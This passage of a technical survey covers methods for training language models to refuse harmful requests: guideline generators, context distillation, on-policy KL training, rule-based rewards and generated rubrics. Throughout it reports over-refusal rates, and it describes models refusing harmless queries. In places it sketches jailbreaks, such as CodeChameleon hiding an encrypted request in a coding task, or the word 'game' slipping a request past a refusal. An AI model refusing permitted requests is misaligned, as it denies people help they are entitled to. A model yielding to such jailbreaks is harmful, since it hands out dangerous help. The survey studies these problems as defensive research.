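| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 19.34% | 1.53% | 1.83% | 7.31% |
| Vicuna-7B | 63.18% | 8.96% | 2.91% | 4.01% |
| Vicuna-13B | 61.48% (corrected) | 11.63% | 1.33% | 1.83% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average drop in attack success of 34.17 percentage points, but this figure is too low because of an arithmetical error that remains in the published version. The paper gives Vicuna-13B's average without guidelines as 42.10%, but the five results behind it average 61.48%. Leaving out the highest result, 96.92%, and still dividing by five gives the printed number. With the correct average, the drop is about 40.6 points.

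A larger uncertainty comes from counting attacks as successful by searching answers for certain phrases. When GPT-3.5-turbo rechecked the answers counted as successes with guidelines, it classified between 27% (for Vicuna-7B on one set of jailbreaks) and 93% (for Llama-2 on another) as harmless. Attack success with guidelines was therefore lower than the table shows. The answers given without guidelines were not rechecked in the same way, so the true size of the drop is unknown.

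The false-refusal rates come from 400 queries from the same two collections that supplied the generator's ordinary training queries. Few of these queries are likely to sound dangerous, yet the rate for Llama-2 quadrupled. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the model follows instructions more strictly. A rival defence, which has the responder analyse the user's intention before answering, stopped nearly all attacks on Llama-2 but led it to refuse 37.72% of the ordinary queries.

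The generator needs harmless examples as much as the responder does. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on guidelines for jailbreaks, average attack success against Vicuna-13B fell from 9.16% to 4.96% on the four sets in this comparison. But false refusals rose from 1.83% to 2.85%, presumably because a generator trained only on attacks learns to flag harmless queries as risky.

All these results come from giving the model guidelines when it answers. A developer could use the same generator for refusal training by pairing the guided answers with the queries without the guidelines, as Luo and colleagues did for Labrador, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

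### Drafting, scoring and rewriting

In neither system does anything check the text of a new guideline before the responder uses it. Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, add such a check. One model, $M$, writes both the guideline and the answer, and a second model, the critic $C$, reviews them. Let $x$ be the request and $S$ an optional set of seeds, which are example requests with guidelines. In the first stage, the models produce a guideline $g$ as follows:

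$$g_0 = M(x, S), \qquad (f_i, s_i) = C(x, g_i), \qquad g_{i+1} = M(x, g_i, f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is written feedback and $s_i$ is a score from 1 to 5 for how useful the guideline would be in answering the request. A score of at least 4 ends the stage. Otherwise $M$ rewrites the guideline, for at most four rounds. If the fourth draft also scores below 4, the program uses the final rewrite without scoring it.

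The second stage repeats the loop for the answer, with the same threshold and limit on rounds. $M$ answers the request using the finished guideline, and the critic scores from 1 to 5 how closely the answer follows it.

Neither score measures whether the guideline is right. A guideline earns a 4 for being clear, relevant and a solid guide to answering. The poor guideline for household cleaners is clear and relevant, so it might pass. The flat refusal would then get the top score for following it. For refusal training, the critic would also need the policy as input.

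Zhan and colleagues tested the generated texts as rubrics. They used 2,780 answers to 695 tasks, each with a score from a human. A judge scored the same answers with the help of a rubric, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. With GPT-4o-mini writing the rubrics and acting as judge, the correlations were:

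| Rubric | All eight kinds of task | Safety tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, the best general rubric overall | 0.416 | 0.266 |
| SPRI without seeds | 0.410 | 0.175 |
| SPRI with three human-written seeds per kind of task | 0.472 | 0.385 |
| Written by humans for each task | 0.550 | 0.664 |

Overall, SPRI closes somewhat less than half the gap between the best general rubric and the human-written ones. On safety tasks it is much further behind the human-written rubrics, and without seeds it is worse than the general rubric. Much of SPRI's advantage with GPT-4o-mini therefore comes from a few good examples written by people. But the seeds did not help Prometheus-2, a model built for evaluating answers, whose safety correlation was 0.200 with seeds and 0.233 without.

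Zhan and colleagues also used SPRI to produce training data. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a guideline and an answer for each of 10,000 requests from one general dataset and 50,000 from another. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on the requests and answers, leaving out the guidelines, and tested these models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.03% before this training and about 56% after it, with either dataset. Training on the larger model's plain answers gave about 51%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the guidelines. Using the six seed guidelines for every request gave just under 54%, so writing a guideline for each query added a little over two points. Every kind of fine-tuning lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score from its initial 66.11%, though SPRI lowered it least.

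These gains are in truthfulness. Zhan and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on five other benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and common sense, where the methods differed less. None of the six benchmarks measures refusal, and a model that is better at rejecting a false claim about exercise isn't necessarily better at distinguishing a safety question from a request for a weapon.

### Seeds, critics and length

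Seeds can shape a guideline even when they have nothing to do with the request. Zhan and colleagues' six default seeds cover sensitive subjects such as disability, gender roles and abortion. When a user asked how to make pho, a Vietnamese soup, spicier, the guideline called for "cultural sensitivity". When another user asked whether the body weakens without exercise, the guideline warned against stereotypes about age and disability, and more than half of the answer dealt with these subjects. The prompt's example of a principle, which concerned discrimination, may also have contributed.

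If all the seeds for refusal training were about harmful requests, the generator could write overly cautious guidelines for harmless ones. A better set would pair harmless requests with harmful ones that look similar, such as a question about which cleaners to keep apart and a request for a way to gas a room with them. Some of the seed guidelines should tell the responder to answer in full.

A developer can check a draft guideline by having another model criticise it, as in SPRI, or by testing how the responder behaves when given it, as in GuidelineLLM. A critic model can assess any draft, but it may approve a guideline that is clear but wrong. Testing the responder catches a guideline that causes a needless refusal, but only if the developer already knows the query is harmless. The developer can also combine the two by having the critic read the guideline first and then checking the responder's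 answer.

Checking only whether a model refuses a harmful request would still accept bad refusals. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, includes a scale for rating refusals. A refusal scores 1 if it gives no reason or a wrong one, and 5 if it explains the danger and offers a safe alternative. The judge receives only the answer and must assume that the query may be harmful, so this scale would not suit harmless questions.

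There is less evidence on how long a guideline should be. SPRI limits it to 128 words, while *Evolving Contextual Safety* limits each stored piece of advice to 50. Zhang and colleagues varied the maximum number of guidelines per query. Increasing it from three to seven lowered the average attack success rate against Llama-2 from 1.92% to 1.52%, but raised it against Vicuna-13B from 9.16% to 11.08%. A responder with weaker safety training may do better with fewer guidelines.

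*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses a longer format, in which a generator writes a reference document about each prompt under seven fixed headings. The document restates the request as a plain task, states what a correct answer should achieve, and lists constraints such as relevant laws. If the prompt hides its purpose behind a fictional game or coded language, the generator has to state the underlying request. For an unsafe prompt, the document also describes how to refuse and whether to redirect the user. The model trains on the documents themselves, so they don't lengthen the prompt when a user asks a question. Shorter guidelines could also open by restating the request, because any misreading will then be visible in the first line.

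### A library, fresh text or one policy for a domain

Luo and colleagues compared guidelines from their library with new ones that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote for each test question. Vicuna answered each question using both kinds, and GPT-4 judged the answer based on library guidelines better 93 times and the other answer better 92 times, with 21 ties. New guidelines did better on questions about harm, and library guidelines did better on questions about helpfulness and honesty. Writing new guidelines added about 26 times as much overhead, which matters mostly when users are waiting. A developer preparing training data writes each guideline only once, so the slower method is practical there.

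An advantage of a library is that once people correct an entry, every later retrieval uses the corrected version. But 33,000 entries are a lot to read, and none of them will specifically address an attack unlike those the library was built from. *Evolving Contextual Safety* deals with new kinds of attack by adding advice to a memory while the model is in use. A developer can also generalise from a few examples of a new attack and write one pattern guideline for the whole family.

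When many requests depend on the same boundary, a single policy for the whole domain may be enough. Manoranjan and colleagues' prompt for category guidelines shows how writing for a domain differs from writing for a query. The generator receives the universal guidelines and the name of a harm category, and must add precise rules for the risks specific to that category. It may not repeat the universal guidelines, refer to any particular user's prompt or include refusal language. The ban on refusal language makes sense because the rules are used to rewrite users' prompts into safe alternatives, on the assumption that the user means well.

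A generator can also research a domain first. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, describe a system that starts from a one-sentence definition of a domain, such as self-harm. It searches the web and extracts rules from the results, then removes vague or redundant ones and sorts the rest into sections. It chooses its next searches based on the gaps in that draft.

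They gave the finished policy to a small model that labelled content as safe or unsafe, and measured its F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Averaged across five domains, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.752 with the definition alone, 0.792 with the policy, and 0.707 with six labelled examples in place of a policy. The test concerns moderation, so it doesn't show how a model would refuse or what it would say instead.

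In a second test, on advertisements, the generated policy scored 0.908 for exploitative content, close to the 0.920 for a policy written by human experts. For claims about finance, the generated policy scored 0.597, compared with 0.833 for the experts' policy. Wu and colleagues explain that the finance category depends on the company's own compliance language, which a web search can't find.

Labelled examples may help where the rules are private. In *MAC*, Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) learn a set of rules from 160 documents in which people have marked private information. One model applies the current rules, and another looks at the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. The system keeps a change only if it improves the score on the same batch of documents. One resulting rule for legal texts is to mark specific dates of personal events, such as births, but not vague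 references to time. Thareja and colleagues tested the method on tagging private information and choosing software tools, but not on refusal. For refusal, it would need requests that the developer's own staff had sorted into those to answer and those to refuse.

A domain policy on household chemicals could require the model to name dangerous combinations and leave out quantities, which would cover most questions about cleaners. A guideline written for the individual query is more useful when the details of the request change the right answer, for example when a user has already mixed two products and feels dizzy, or wants to use the fumes on a wasps' nest.

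## Training the model to answer without the guideline

Context distillation lets a developer drop the guideline from the prompt after training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method, using a prompt of 14 sample conversations with a helpful and honest assistant. The researchers trained a model without the prompt to imitate the probabilities that the prompted model gave to each possible next token. On many tests, the trained model did about as well as the prompted one.

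None of the sample conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet larger models given the prompt still scored better on harmlessness tests. A text can therefore affect refusals without mentioning them, but the developer then has little control over which requests the model refuses. Later projects distil texts that state what to refuse.

### Two ways to copy a guided answer

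In the supervised form, a model $P_0$ answers the request $x$ with the guideline $g$ in its prompt, and the model in training, $P_\theta$, learns that answer from the request alone:

$$y \sim P_0(\cdot \mid g, x), \qquad L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The guideline affects which answer $P_0$ generates but does not appear in the loss. Luo and colleagues trained Labrador this way.

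In the on-policy form, the model in training writes the answer itself, without the guideline. A copy of the model then receives the guideline, the request and this answer, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training pulls the model's probabilities towards those of the guided copy, $P_T$:

$$\hat{y} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad L(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, P_T(\cdot \mid g, x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

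The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The version above is the reverse KL, where $P$ is the model's own probabilities and $Q$ is the guided copy's. The forward KL swaps $P$ and $Q$.

This example shows how each form changes the model at one token. Suppose a user asks how to fill a room with gas from household cleaners, and the answer can start with only three tokens. "Mix" starts the instructions, "Sorry" starts a flat refusal, and "Breathing" starts a warning about what the gas does. The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The last three columns show the direction and relative size of the change in each raw score after one small training step.

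| First token | Model | Guided copy | One supervised answer starting "Breathing" | Average over many supervised answers | On-policy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mix" | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.70 | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.51 |
| "Breathing" | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.42 |

Training on a single supervised answer makes "Breathing" more likely and everything else less likely, including "Sorry", which the guided copy would often produce. Averaged over many sampled answers, the change for each word is the guided copy's probability minus the model's. The reverse KL uses all the probabilities, but weights them by the model's current probabilities. It therefore raises "Sorry" the most, although the guided copy gives "Breathing" a higher probability. Both losses are lowest when the probabilities match, but a short run with the reverse KL could leave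 the model giving more flat refusals than the guided copy would.

The two forms also train the model at different points in an answer. Guided answers hardly ever start with "Mix", so supervised training includes almost no examples of how to continue from there. In on-policy training the model often writes "Mix", and the guided copy can then favour a continuation such as "Mixing these products can kill you". This gives the model practice in recovering from a bad start.

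### Fixed rules, label hints and documents for each prompt

Four projects from 2026 apply these ideas with different kinds of guiding text. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed policy, adapted from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fixed rules, five on safety and five on being helpful. If the model still fails to refuse a harmful request, *STAR-S* adds a hint that the request is harmful.

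*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the guided copy the same hint for every harmful request and another for every harmless one, so the hint depends only on the request's label. Only *Safety Mid-Training* uses a text written separately for each query, the reference document with seven headings. The generator that writes this document receives the query, its label and a reference answer.

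The projects use different judges and test sets, so their attack success rates are comparable only within a project.

### Who writes the answers

PolicyAlign does not need safe answers written in advance. A strong model, such as GPT-5.4, receives the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The model in training answers them and is trained to match the probabilities from a guided copy of itself, which has the policy in its prompt. During training, the copy's parameters slowly follow the model's. A general run takes 50 steps of 128 answers each.

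Wu, Fang and colleagues compared this with putting the policy in the prompt, and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safe answers from the model that wrote the requests. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | Attack success, average of four tests | Harmless XSTest questions fully answered | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.52% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.29% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
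| SFT | 8.03% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 6.95% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

A model trained with PolicyAlign is only slightly safer than one trained with SFT, but it answers more harmless questions and keeps its ability in mathematics. However, SFT used both a different loss function and another model's answers, so the drop in mathematical ability could come from imitating that model's style.

The same method worked when professional codes of conduct replaced the general policy. Using the code of the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, lowered average harmfulness on one set of financial requests from 4.294 to 2.212 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model still fully answered 99.32% of harmless financial questions, compared with 85.63% after SFT.

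STAR-S uses the supervised form, but the model generates its own training data over several rounds. In each round, the current model reasons about 5,000 safety examples with the rules in its prompt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues filter the results and fine-tune the original model on them with the rules removed. The fine-tuned model then generates the data for the next round. The table gives results after two rounds, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmless questions. It corrects two of the paper's averages for Qwen3-14B that do not match the individual results: attack success for STAR-S and over-refusal with the rules in the prompt.

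| Method | R1-Qwen-14B: attack success | R1-Qwen-14B: over-refusal | Qwen3-14B: attack success | Qwen3-14B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.1% | 12.9% | 79.2% | 6.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 15.6% | 12.9% | 16.2% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary context distillation | 18.9% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 14.0% |
| STAR-S | 6.4% | 11.6% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

Ordinary context distillation does about as well as keeping the rules in the prompt, much as it did in the 2021 experiments. STAR-S does considerably better, with almost no further change in over-refusal. Much of its advantage comes from resisting CodeChameleon, an attack that encrypts the request and places it inside a programming task. On Qwen3-14B, this attack succeeded 34% of the time after ordinary distillation and 5% of the time after STAR-S.

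A developer could instead have a stronger model write the guided answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote them under the same rules, attack success fell to 7.1% for R1-Qwen-14B and about 10% (also a corrected average) for Qwen3-14B. These rates are lower than after training on the models' own answers from ordinary distillation, but higher than after training on their own answers from STAR-S.

*Safety Mid-Training* also found little benefit from having a stronger model write the training text. Models trained on text by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had attack success rates of 11.9%, 7.6% and 4.0% at three model sizes, compared with 8.4%, 6.6% and 4.9% for models trained on their own text. Even the weaker models had a reference answer to work from when writing, which may have narrowed the gap.

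### When the guided copy cannot rescue an answer

On-policy training depends on the guided copy being able to safely finish an answer it would never have started. Liu and colleagues test this by having the model write the beginning of an answer to a harmful request and the guided copy finish it. The teacher rescue rate is the share of these answers that end safely. Early in training, this rate falls steeply as the beginning gets longer. After a long beginning, the guided copy's probabilities may favour continuing the harmful answer, and the model would learn from them.

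EOPSA therefore limits how much the model writes. Every 50 steps it measures the rescue rate after 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and sets the limit to the longest of these lengths at which the guided copy succeeds at least 75% of the time. On Qwen3-1.7B the limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 steps, once the model had begun to write safer openings.

EOPSA keeps its guided copy fixed, unlike PolicyAlign. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the copy with the newly trained model every 100 steps, without EOPSA's limits on length and tokens. Attack success on the 1.7B model fell from 16.5% to 8.4%, but its average score on mathematics, science and coding fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. PolicyAlign updates its copy gradually and uses short training runs, which may be why its models did not decline in the same way.

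### Whether to keep the reasoning

Context distillation can remove the reasoning from a model's answers. For example, a model can add numbers step by step under a detailed prompt and then learn to write the sum directly. STAR-S and deliberative alignment keep the reasoning for refusals, so the model learns to work through the rules before it answers.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues also make the reasoning harder. They take a stretch of what the original model wrote when it had no rules, which often leads towards a harmful answer, and put it at the start of the model's reasoning. The model has to notice the problem and change course. With $\hat{z}$ for the flawed start, $z$ for the rest of the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, the loss is

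$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(z, y \mid x, \hat{z})$$

The flawed start is part of the input, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. Supervised training then gives the model some of the practice in recovering from flawed starts that it would get from on-policy training. Removing the flawed starts from the training data made the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

*Safety Mid-Training* trains the model on both the reasoning and the guiding document. The base model first writes the document for a prompt, then writes its reasoning and an answer with the document in its context. Some training records contain the prompt, reasoning and answer without the document, which is ordinary context distillation. Others contain only the document, as plain text.

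This training happens after the base model's general training and before it learns to follow instructions. It cut the attack success rate from 30.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 34.1% to 6.6% for the 4B model, and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the 8B model. Scores on general tasks rose.

Training on the documents as well as the reasoning made little difference. After a further round of fine-tuning, models trained on the reasoning alone had attack success rates of 9.9%, 5.5% and 4.2%, while models trained on both had rates of 9.2%, 5.9% and 3.9%. A document written for each query therefore seems to matter mainly because of the reasoning and answers it leads to. The paper does not report results for training on reasoning written without a document.

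The training setup may matter more than these choices. When the researchers used the reasoning records for ordinary SFT on the 4B model, attack success was 22.8%, compared with 7.5% when they used them for mid-training. They attribute the difference to the stage of training, but both runs started from the same base model, so the cause may be more specific. For example, mid-training also trains the model on the words of the prompt.

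### What to filter

With the supervised form, a developer can discard bad answers before training. STAR-S uses a classifier to keep refusals of harmful requests and real answers to harmless ones, without checking the quality of the reasoning. *Safety Mid-Training* uses a stricter filter, in which a judge checks whether the reasoning identifies what the user wants, uses facts from the document correctly and explains the consequences of answering. The judge also scores quality from 1 to 5. The developer keeps the best candidate that scores at least 4, and drops the prompt if none passes after three rounds of new attempts.

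On-policy training has no stock of finished answers to filter, so PolicyAlign filters the requests. For each one, the model writes an answer $y_S$ without the policy and the guided copy writes an answer $y_T$ with it. The score is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the unguided model gives to the two answers:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|y_S|}\log P_\theta(y_S \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_T|}\log P_\theta(y_T \mid x)$$

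If the averages are −0.4 and −1.9, the score is 1.5, which means the policy leads to an answer the model would have been unlikely to give without it. If the averages are nearly equal, the policy changes little. Training uses the requests with the highest scores.

Compared with choosing requests at random, this filter reduced attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 25.9% to 12.4% on the WildJailbreak test and from 28.0% to 15.8% on the Fortress test. SFT scored 13.7% and 17.8%, so without the filter PolicyAlign would have been less safe than SFT on both.

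A guided answer can score high without being better, because an oddly worded refusal would also be unlikely under the unguided model. Liu and colleagues found this problem in individual tokens. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between the model and its guided copy, but 71% of those tokens had no bearing on safety. In one answer, the guided copy merely gave "handle" a higher probability than "approach".

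EOPSA trains only on tokens where the guided copy's preferred word signals a turn towards refusal ("First" becomes "But"), a check on the request ("use" becomes "avoid") or an explicit mention of risk ("illegal"). GPT-4o drew up the word lists beforehand. On Qwen3-1.7B, the token filter and the limit on length each helped:

| Training | Attack success | False refusals | Average reasoning score | Tokens trained on per answer |
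|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 0.2% | 62.8% | None |
| Standard on-policy | 16.5% | 6.8% | 60.5% | 654 |
| With the limit on length | 13.9% | 6.8% | 60.5% | 473 |
| With the token filter | 10.8% | 7.4% | 61.2% | 8.8 |
| EOPSA, with both | 8.9% | 6.2% | 61.7% | 7.4 |

Choosing tokens by meaning also worked better than choosing those with the largest divergence. When about 2% of tokens were chosen, attack success was 10.0% for choosing by meaning, 14.7% by divergence and 19.6% at random. False refusals did not improve on every model. For a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, EOPSA cut attack success from 54.8% to 3.9% but raised false refusals from 1.4% to 14.6%. The false refusal rate with the standard on-policy method was 5.4%.

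### How to mix harmful and harmless requests

*Safety Mid-Training* varied the share of unsafe prompts in a fixed amount of data to test how many harmless requests a model needs. With only unsafe prompts, attack success fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and the model became worse at general tasks. A mix with 25% unsafe prompts gave the best balance, close to the 23% in the main dataset of about 185,000 prompts.

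PolicyAlign seems to be an exception. Its method generates only harmful requests, yet its models still answered most harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B fully answered 92.0% of harmless XSTest questions before training and 90.0% after. With the policy in the prompt, it fully answered only 68.8%. The policy makes the guided copy over-cautious about harmless questions, but the model never trains on them, so it may not learn that caution. The run is also short, and the model learns from a copy of itself, which limits how much it can change. A longer run on harmful requests alone could still end like the one in *Safety Mid-Training*.

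The guiding text can also help limit over-refusal. When Wu, Zhao and colleagues removed its five rules about being helpful, over-refusal rose from 11.6% to 15.9% on one model and from 14.1% to 18.7% on the other, while safety hardly changed.

### Hints that give away the label

EOPSA's hint for harmful requests labels the input as harmful, without explaining why, and instructs the guided copy to identify the risks and refuse with "absolutely no partial compliance". The guided copy therefore does not have to judge whether the request is harmful, but the trained model will later have to do so without the hint.

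Suppose a video game player and someone standing next to a real car both ask how to steal a car. A guideline could include the reason for treating them differently, which is that only the second answer would help steal a real car. Label hints would only mark the first request as harmless and the second as harmful. A model trained with these hints could learn to tell the requests apart by the word "game", just as it might after plain refusal training. An attacker could then get an answer by adding that word.

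Label hints also rule out answers between refusal and full help. EOPSA's hint for harmful requests would prevent the model from giving the general overview of car theft that OpenAI's policy allows. Its hint for harmless requests forbids safety disclaimers, so if a user asked which cleaners work best together, the hint would discourage a warning about mixtures that give off toxic gas.

The model seems to learn more than the verdict. The guided copy has to write out its reasoning, and it can draw on what it already knows about harm. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked for a plan to obtain the floor plan of a fictional secure building without authorisation. The trained model identified unauthorised access as the real aim in its reasoning and refused, while the original model had accepted the fictional setting.

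Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Training only on tokens that signal a check of the request brought attack success on Qwen3-1.7B down to 10.7%, while training only on tokens that signal a turn towards refusal, such as "But", left it at 22.0%. Learning to examine a request seems to have helped more than learning to move towards refusal, even though the same hint produced both kinds of token.

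A model that is given the verdict before it writes the reasons may make them up, even if it writes a separate text for each query. *Safety Mid-Training* prints a document that a base model wrote for the question "How do I give someone bruises?", which was labelled "unsafe". The document describes the question as worded to get round a refusal by implying a fictional purpose, but the question implies no such purpose. The document also says there is no plausible harmless use, then suggests that the user may want help with special-effects make-up.

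STAR-S limits the problem by giving the model only the rules at first and adding the hint if it fails to refuse. Most of the model's reasoning may therefore come from the rules, but it gets the hint on the hardest requests, where it most needs to learn the reasons for refusing. PolicyAlign's policy doesn't include labels for individual requests, so the guided copy has to apply the policy to each one itself. However, every request in the training data is meant to be harmful.

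None of the four projects compares a label hint with a guideline that gives reasons while keeping everything else the same. To do so, one could train two copies of a model on the same requests with the same loss, one using label hints and the other using guidelines with reasons. Both copies could then be tested on new pairs of requests whose wording suggests the opposite of their real purpose, such as a harmless question that sounds violent and a request for a working weapon that sounds like homework.

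## Rewarding answers by written rules and generated rubrics

A developer using a filter only has to decide which answers to keep, but one using a reward also has to decide how much each fault should lower an answer's score. Developers can write one scoring standard for all requests or have a model write a new one for each request.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from 2024 that starts from two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A request for malware and a request to summarise a news report about a crime both concern crime, but they fall into different categories. The behaviour policy then assigns each category one of these response types:

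- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added.
- **Soft refusal:** a reply to someone who talks of harming themselves. It acknowledges how the person feels, gently encourages them to seek help, and gives no methods.
- **Comply:** full help, including with requests close to the boundary, such as a story in which a character commits suicide.

Mu and colleagues found that models judge narrow questions more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. They therefore broke the policies into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's morals, or contains disallowed content. A judge model receives the request, the answer and one proposition, and $\phi_i$ is the probability it gives to "yes".

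A proposition can count for or against an answer depending on the response type. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal loses credit for doing so, for citing a law or policy, or for offering other useful information.

The total reward for answer $y$ to request $x$ is

$$R(x, y) = R_{\text{help}}(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x, y)$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model that learned only from human judgements of helpfulness. The sum also includes five combined features, such as the probability that the answer has every desired property and no unwanted ones.

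To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. One was ideal, two had faults such as a judgemental tone, and one was unacceptable. The weights minimise the average, over pairs of these answers, of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - R(x, y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

This loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. With only about 20 weights for each response type, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

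Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, which calls for a hard refusal under this policy. The table shows scores for three possible answers, using only three propositions and invented numbers. The weights are +2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgemental language and −4 for disallowed content.

| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed content | Sum from the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
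| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 2.09 |
| "I can't help with that. Only a criminal would ask." | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Full instructions | 2.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 | −3.84 | −1.34 |

On helpfulness alone, the instructions would score highest. Adding the rules reverses the order, and each answer scores more than 1 above the next, so the loss is zero. If the weight for judgemental language were −1, the polite refusal would score only 0.74 above the rude one. The loss for that pair would then be 0.26, and fitting would increase the penalty.

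### The comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary human feedback, using models about the size of GPT-4. For the baseline, experienced annotators who knew the same policies rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Members of the research team judged the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. A separate moderation model checked answers to unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

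| Safety training | Unsafe answers, human raters | Over-refusal, human raters | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 26.3% |
| Human feedback | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.1% |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal but led to some unsafe answers. Mu and colleagues summarise the human ratings with an F1 score that combines safety and compliance, and report 97.1 for rule-based rewards against 91.7 for human feedback. But the model with no safety training scored 95.8, so a high F1 score is weak evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

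The first model trained on human feedback refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model never properly learned that refusing them was bad. This data was just 1% of what the reward model was trained on. The researchers added bad refusals to the harmless prompts and trained again, which produced the baseline in the table. The written rules avoid this problem because the judge penalises a needless refusal whenever the model produces one. Constitutional AI first trains a preference model on AI comparisons, and that model can fail to learn part of the standard in the same way.

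The two models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. A smaller model trained without the examples written for the rule-based method refused acceptable requests more often.

### Criteria written for one request

Most of the 21 propositions are about how an answer is written, so the judge still has to interpret the policy on what makes content unsafe. A rubric written for one request can specify in advance what is unsafe for that request. For the question about which household cleaners to keep apart, it might add 3 points for naming the products and 2 for explaining what to do after breathing the fumes, and subtract 5 for giving quantities.

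Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, score an answer by adding the weights $w_k$ of the criteria it meets and dividing by the highest possible total:

$$S(y, R) = \frac{\sum_{k\ \text{met}} w_k}{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k}$$

A good answer about the cleaners scores 1 and a flat refusal scores 0. An answer that gives the warnings and the quantities also scores 0, since 3 + 2 − 5 = 0. Training on these scores would not favour a refusal over instructions for making toxic gas. With a penalty of −8 instead of −5, the unsafe answer would score −0.6.

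Mu and colleagues could fit their weights because the same propositions apply to thousands of answers. A criterion about bleach may apply to only one request, so the generator must supply its weight or the developer must set weights for broad kinds of criteria. *RUBAS* compares these options for groups of criteria and finds little difference. Fixed weights improved safety by 0.1 to 3.0 points over generated ones and changed the models' ability to use tools by at most one point.

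### Checking rubrics against known preferences

A developer who has pairs of better and worse answers can test whether a rubric ranks them correctly. Self-principled critique tuning, which DeepSeek introduced in 2025, uses this test to train a judge. The judge reads a request and several answers, writes principles for that case, critiques each answer under them and gives it a score. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for giving the highest score to the answer already marked as best. The judge sees the answers before it writes its principles, so the principles can depend on the answers, unlike a per-query guideline written beforehand.

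In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use known preferences to select training data for a rubric generator. A model receives a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and writes criteria that explain the difference. Some are hard rules taken from the request, such as a word limit, and others are broader principles about quality. The model then judges the two answers using its own rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the original preference. They fine-tune one 8-billion-parameter model to write such rubrics from the request alone and another to judge with them. Across ten tests of chat and instruction following, the two models together chose the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without this training.

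For refusals, this filter has a weakness similar to that of label hints. Suppose the preferred answer refuses to explain car theft and the rejected one gives instructions. The criterion "the answer declines to help" ranks these answers correctly but doesn't specify what was wrong with the instructions. A developer can expose this by applying the rubric to a second pair of answers to the same request, such as a flat refusal and the general overview that OpenAI's later policy allows. A rubric that rewards only refusing will wrongly score the refusal higher.

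### Training the generator by its effects

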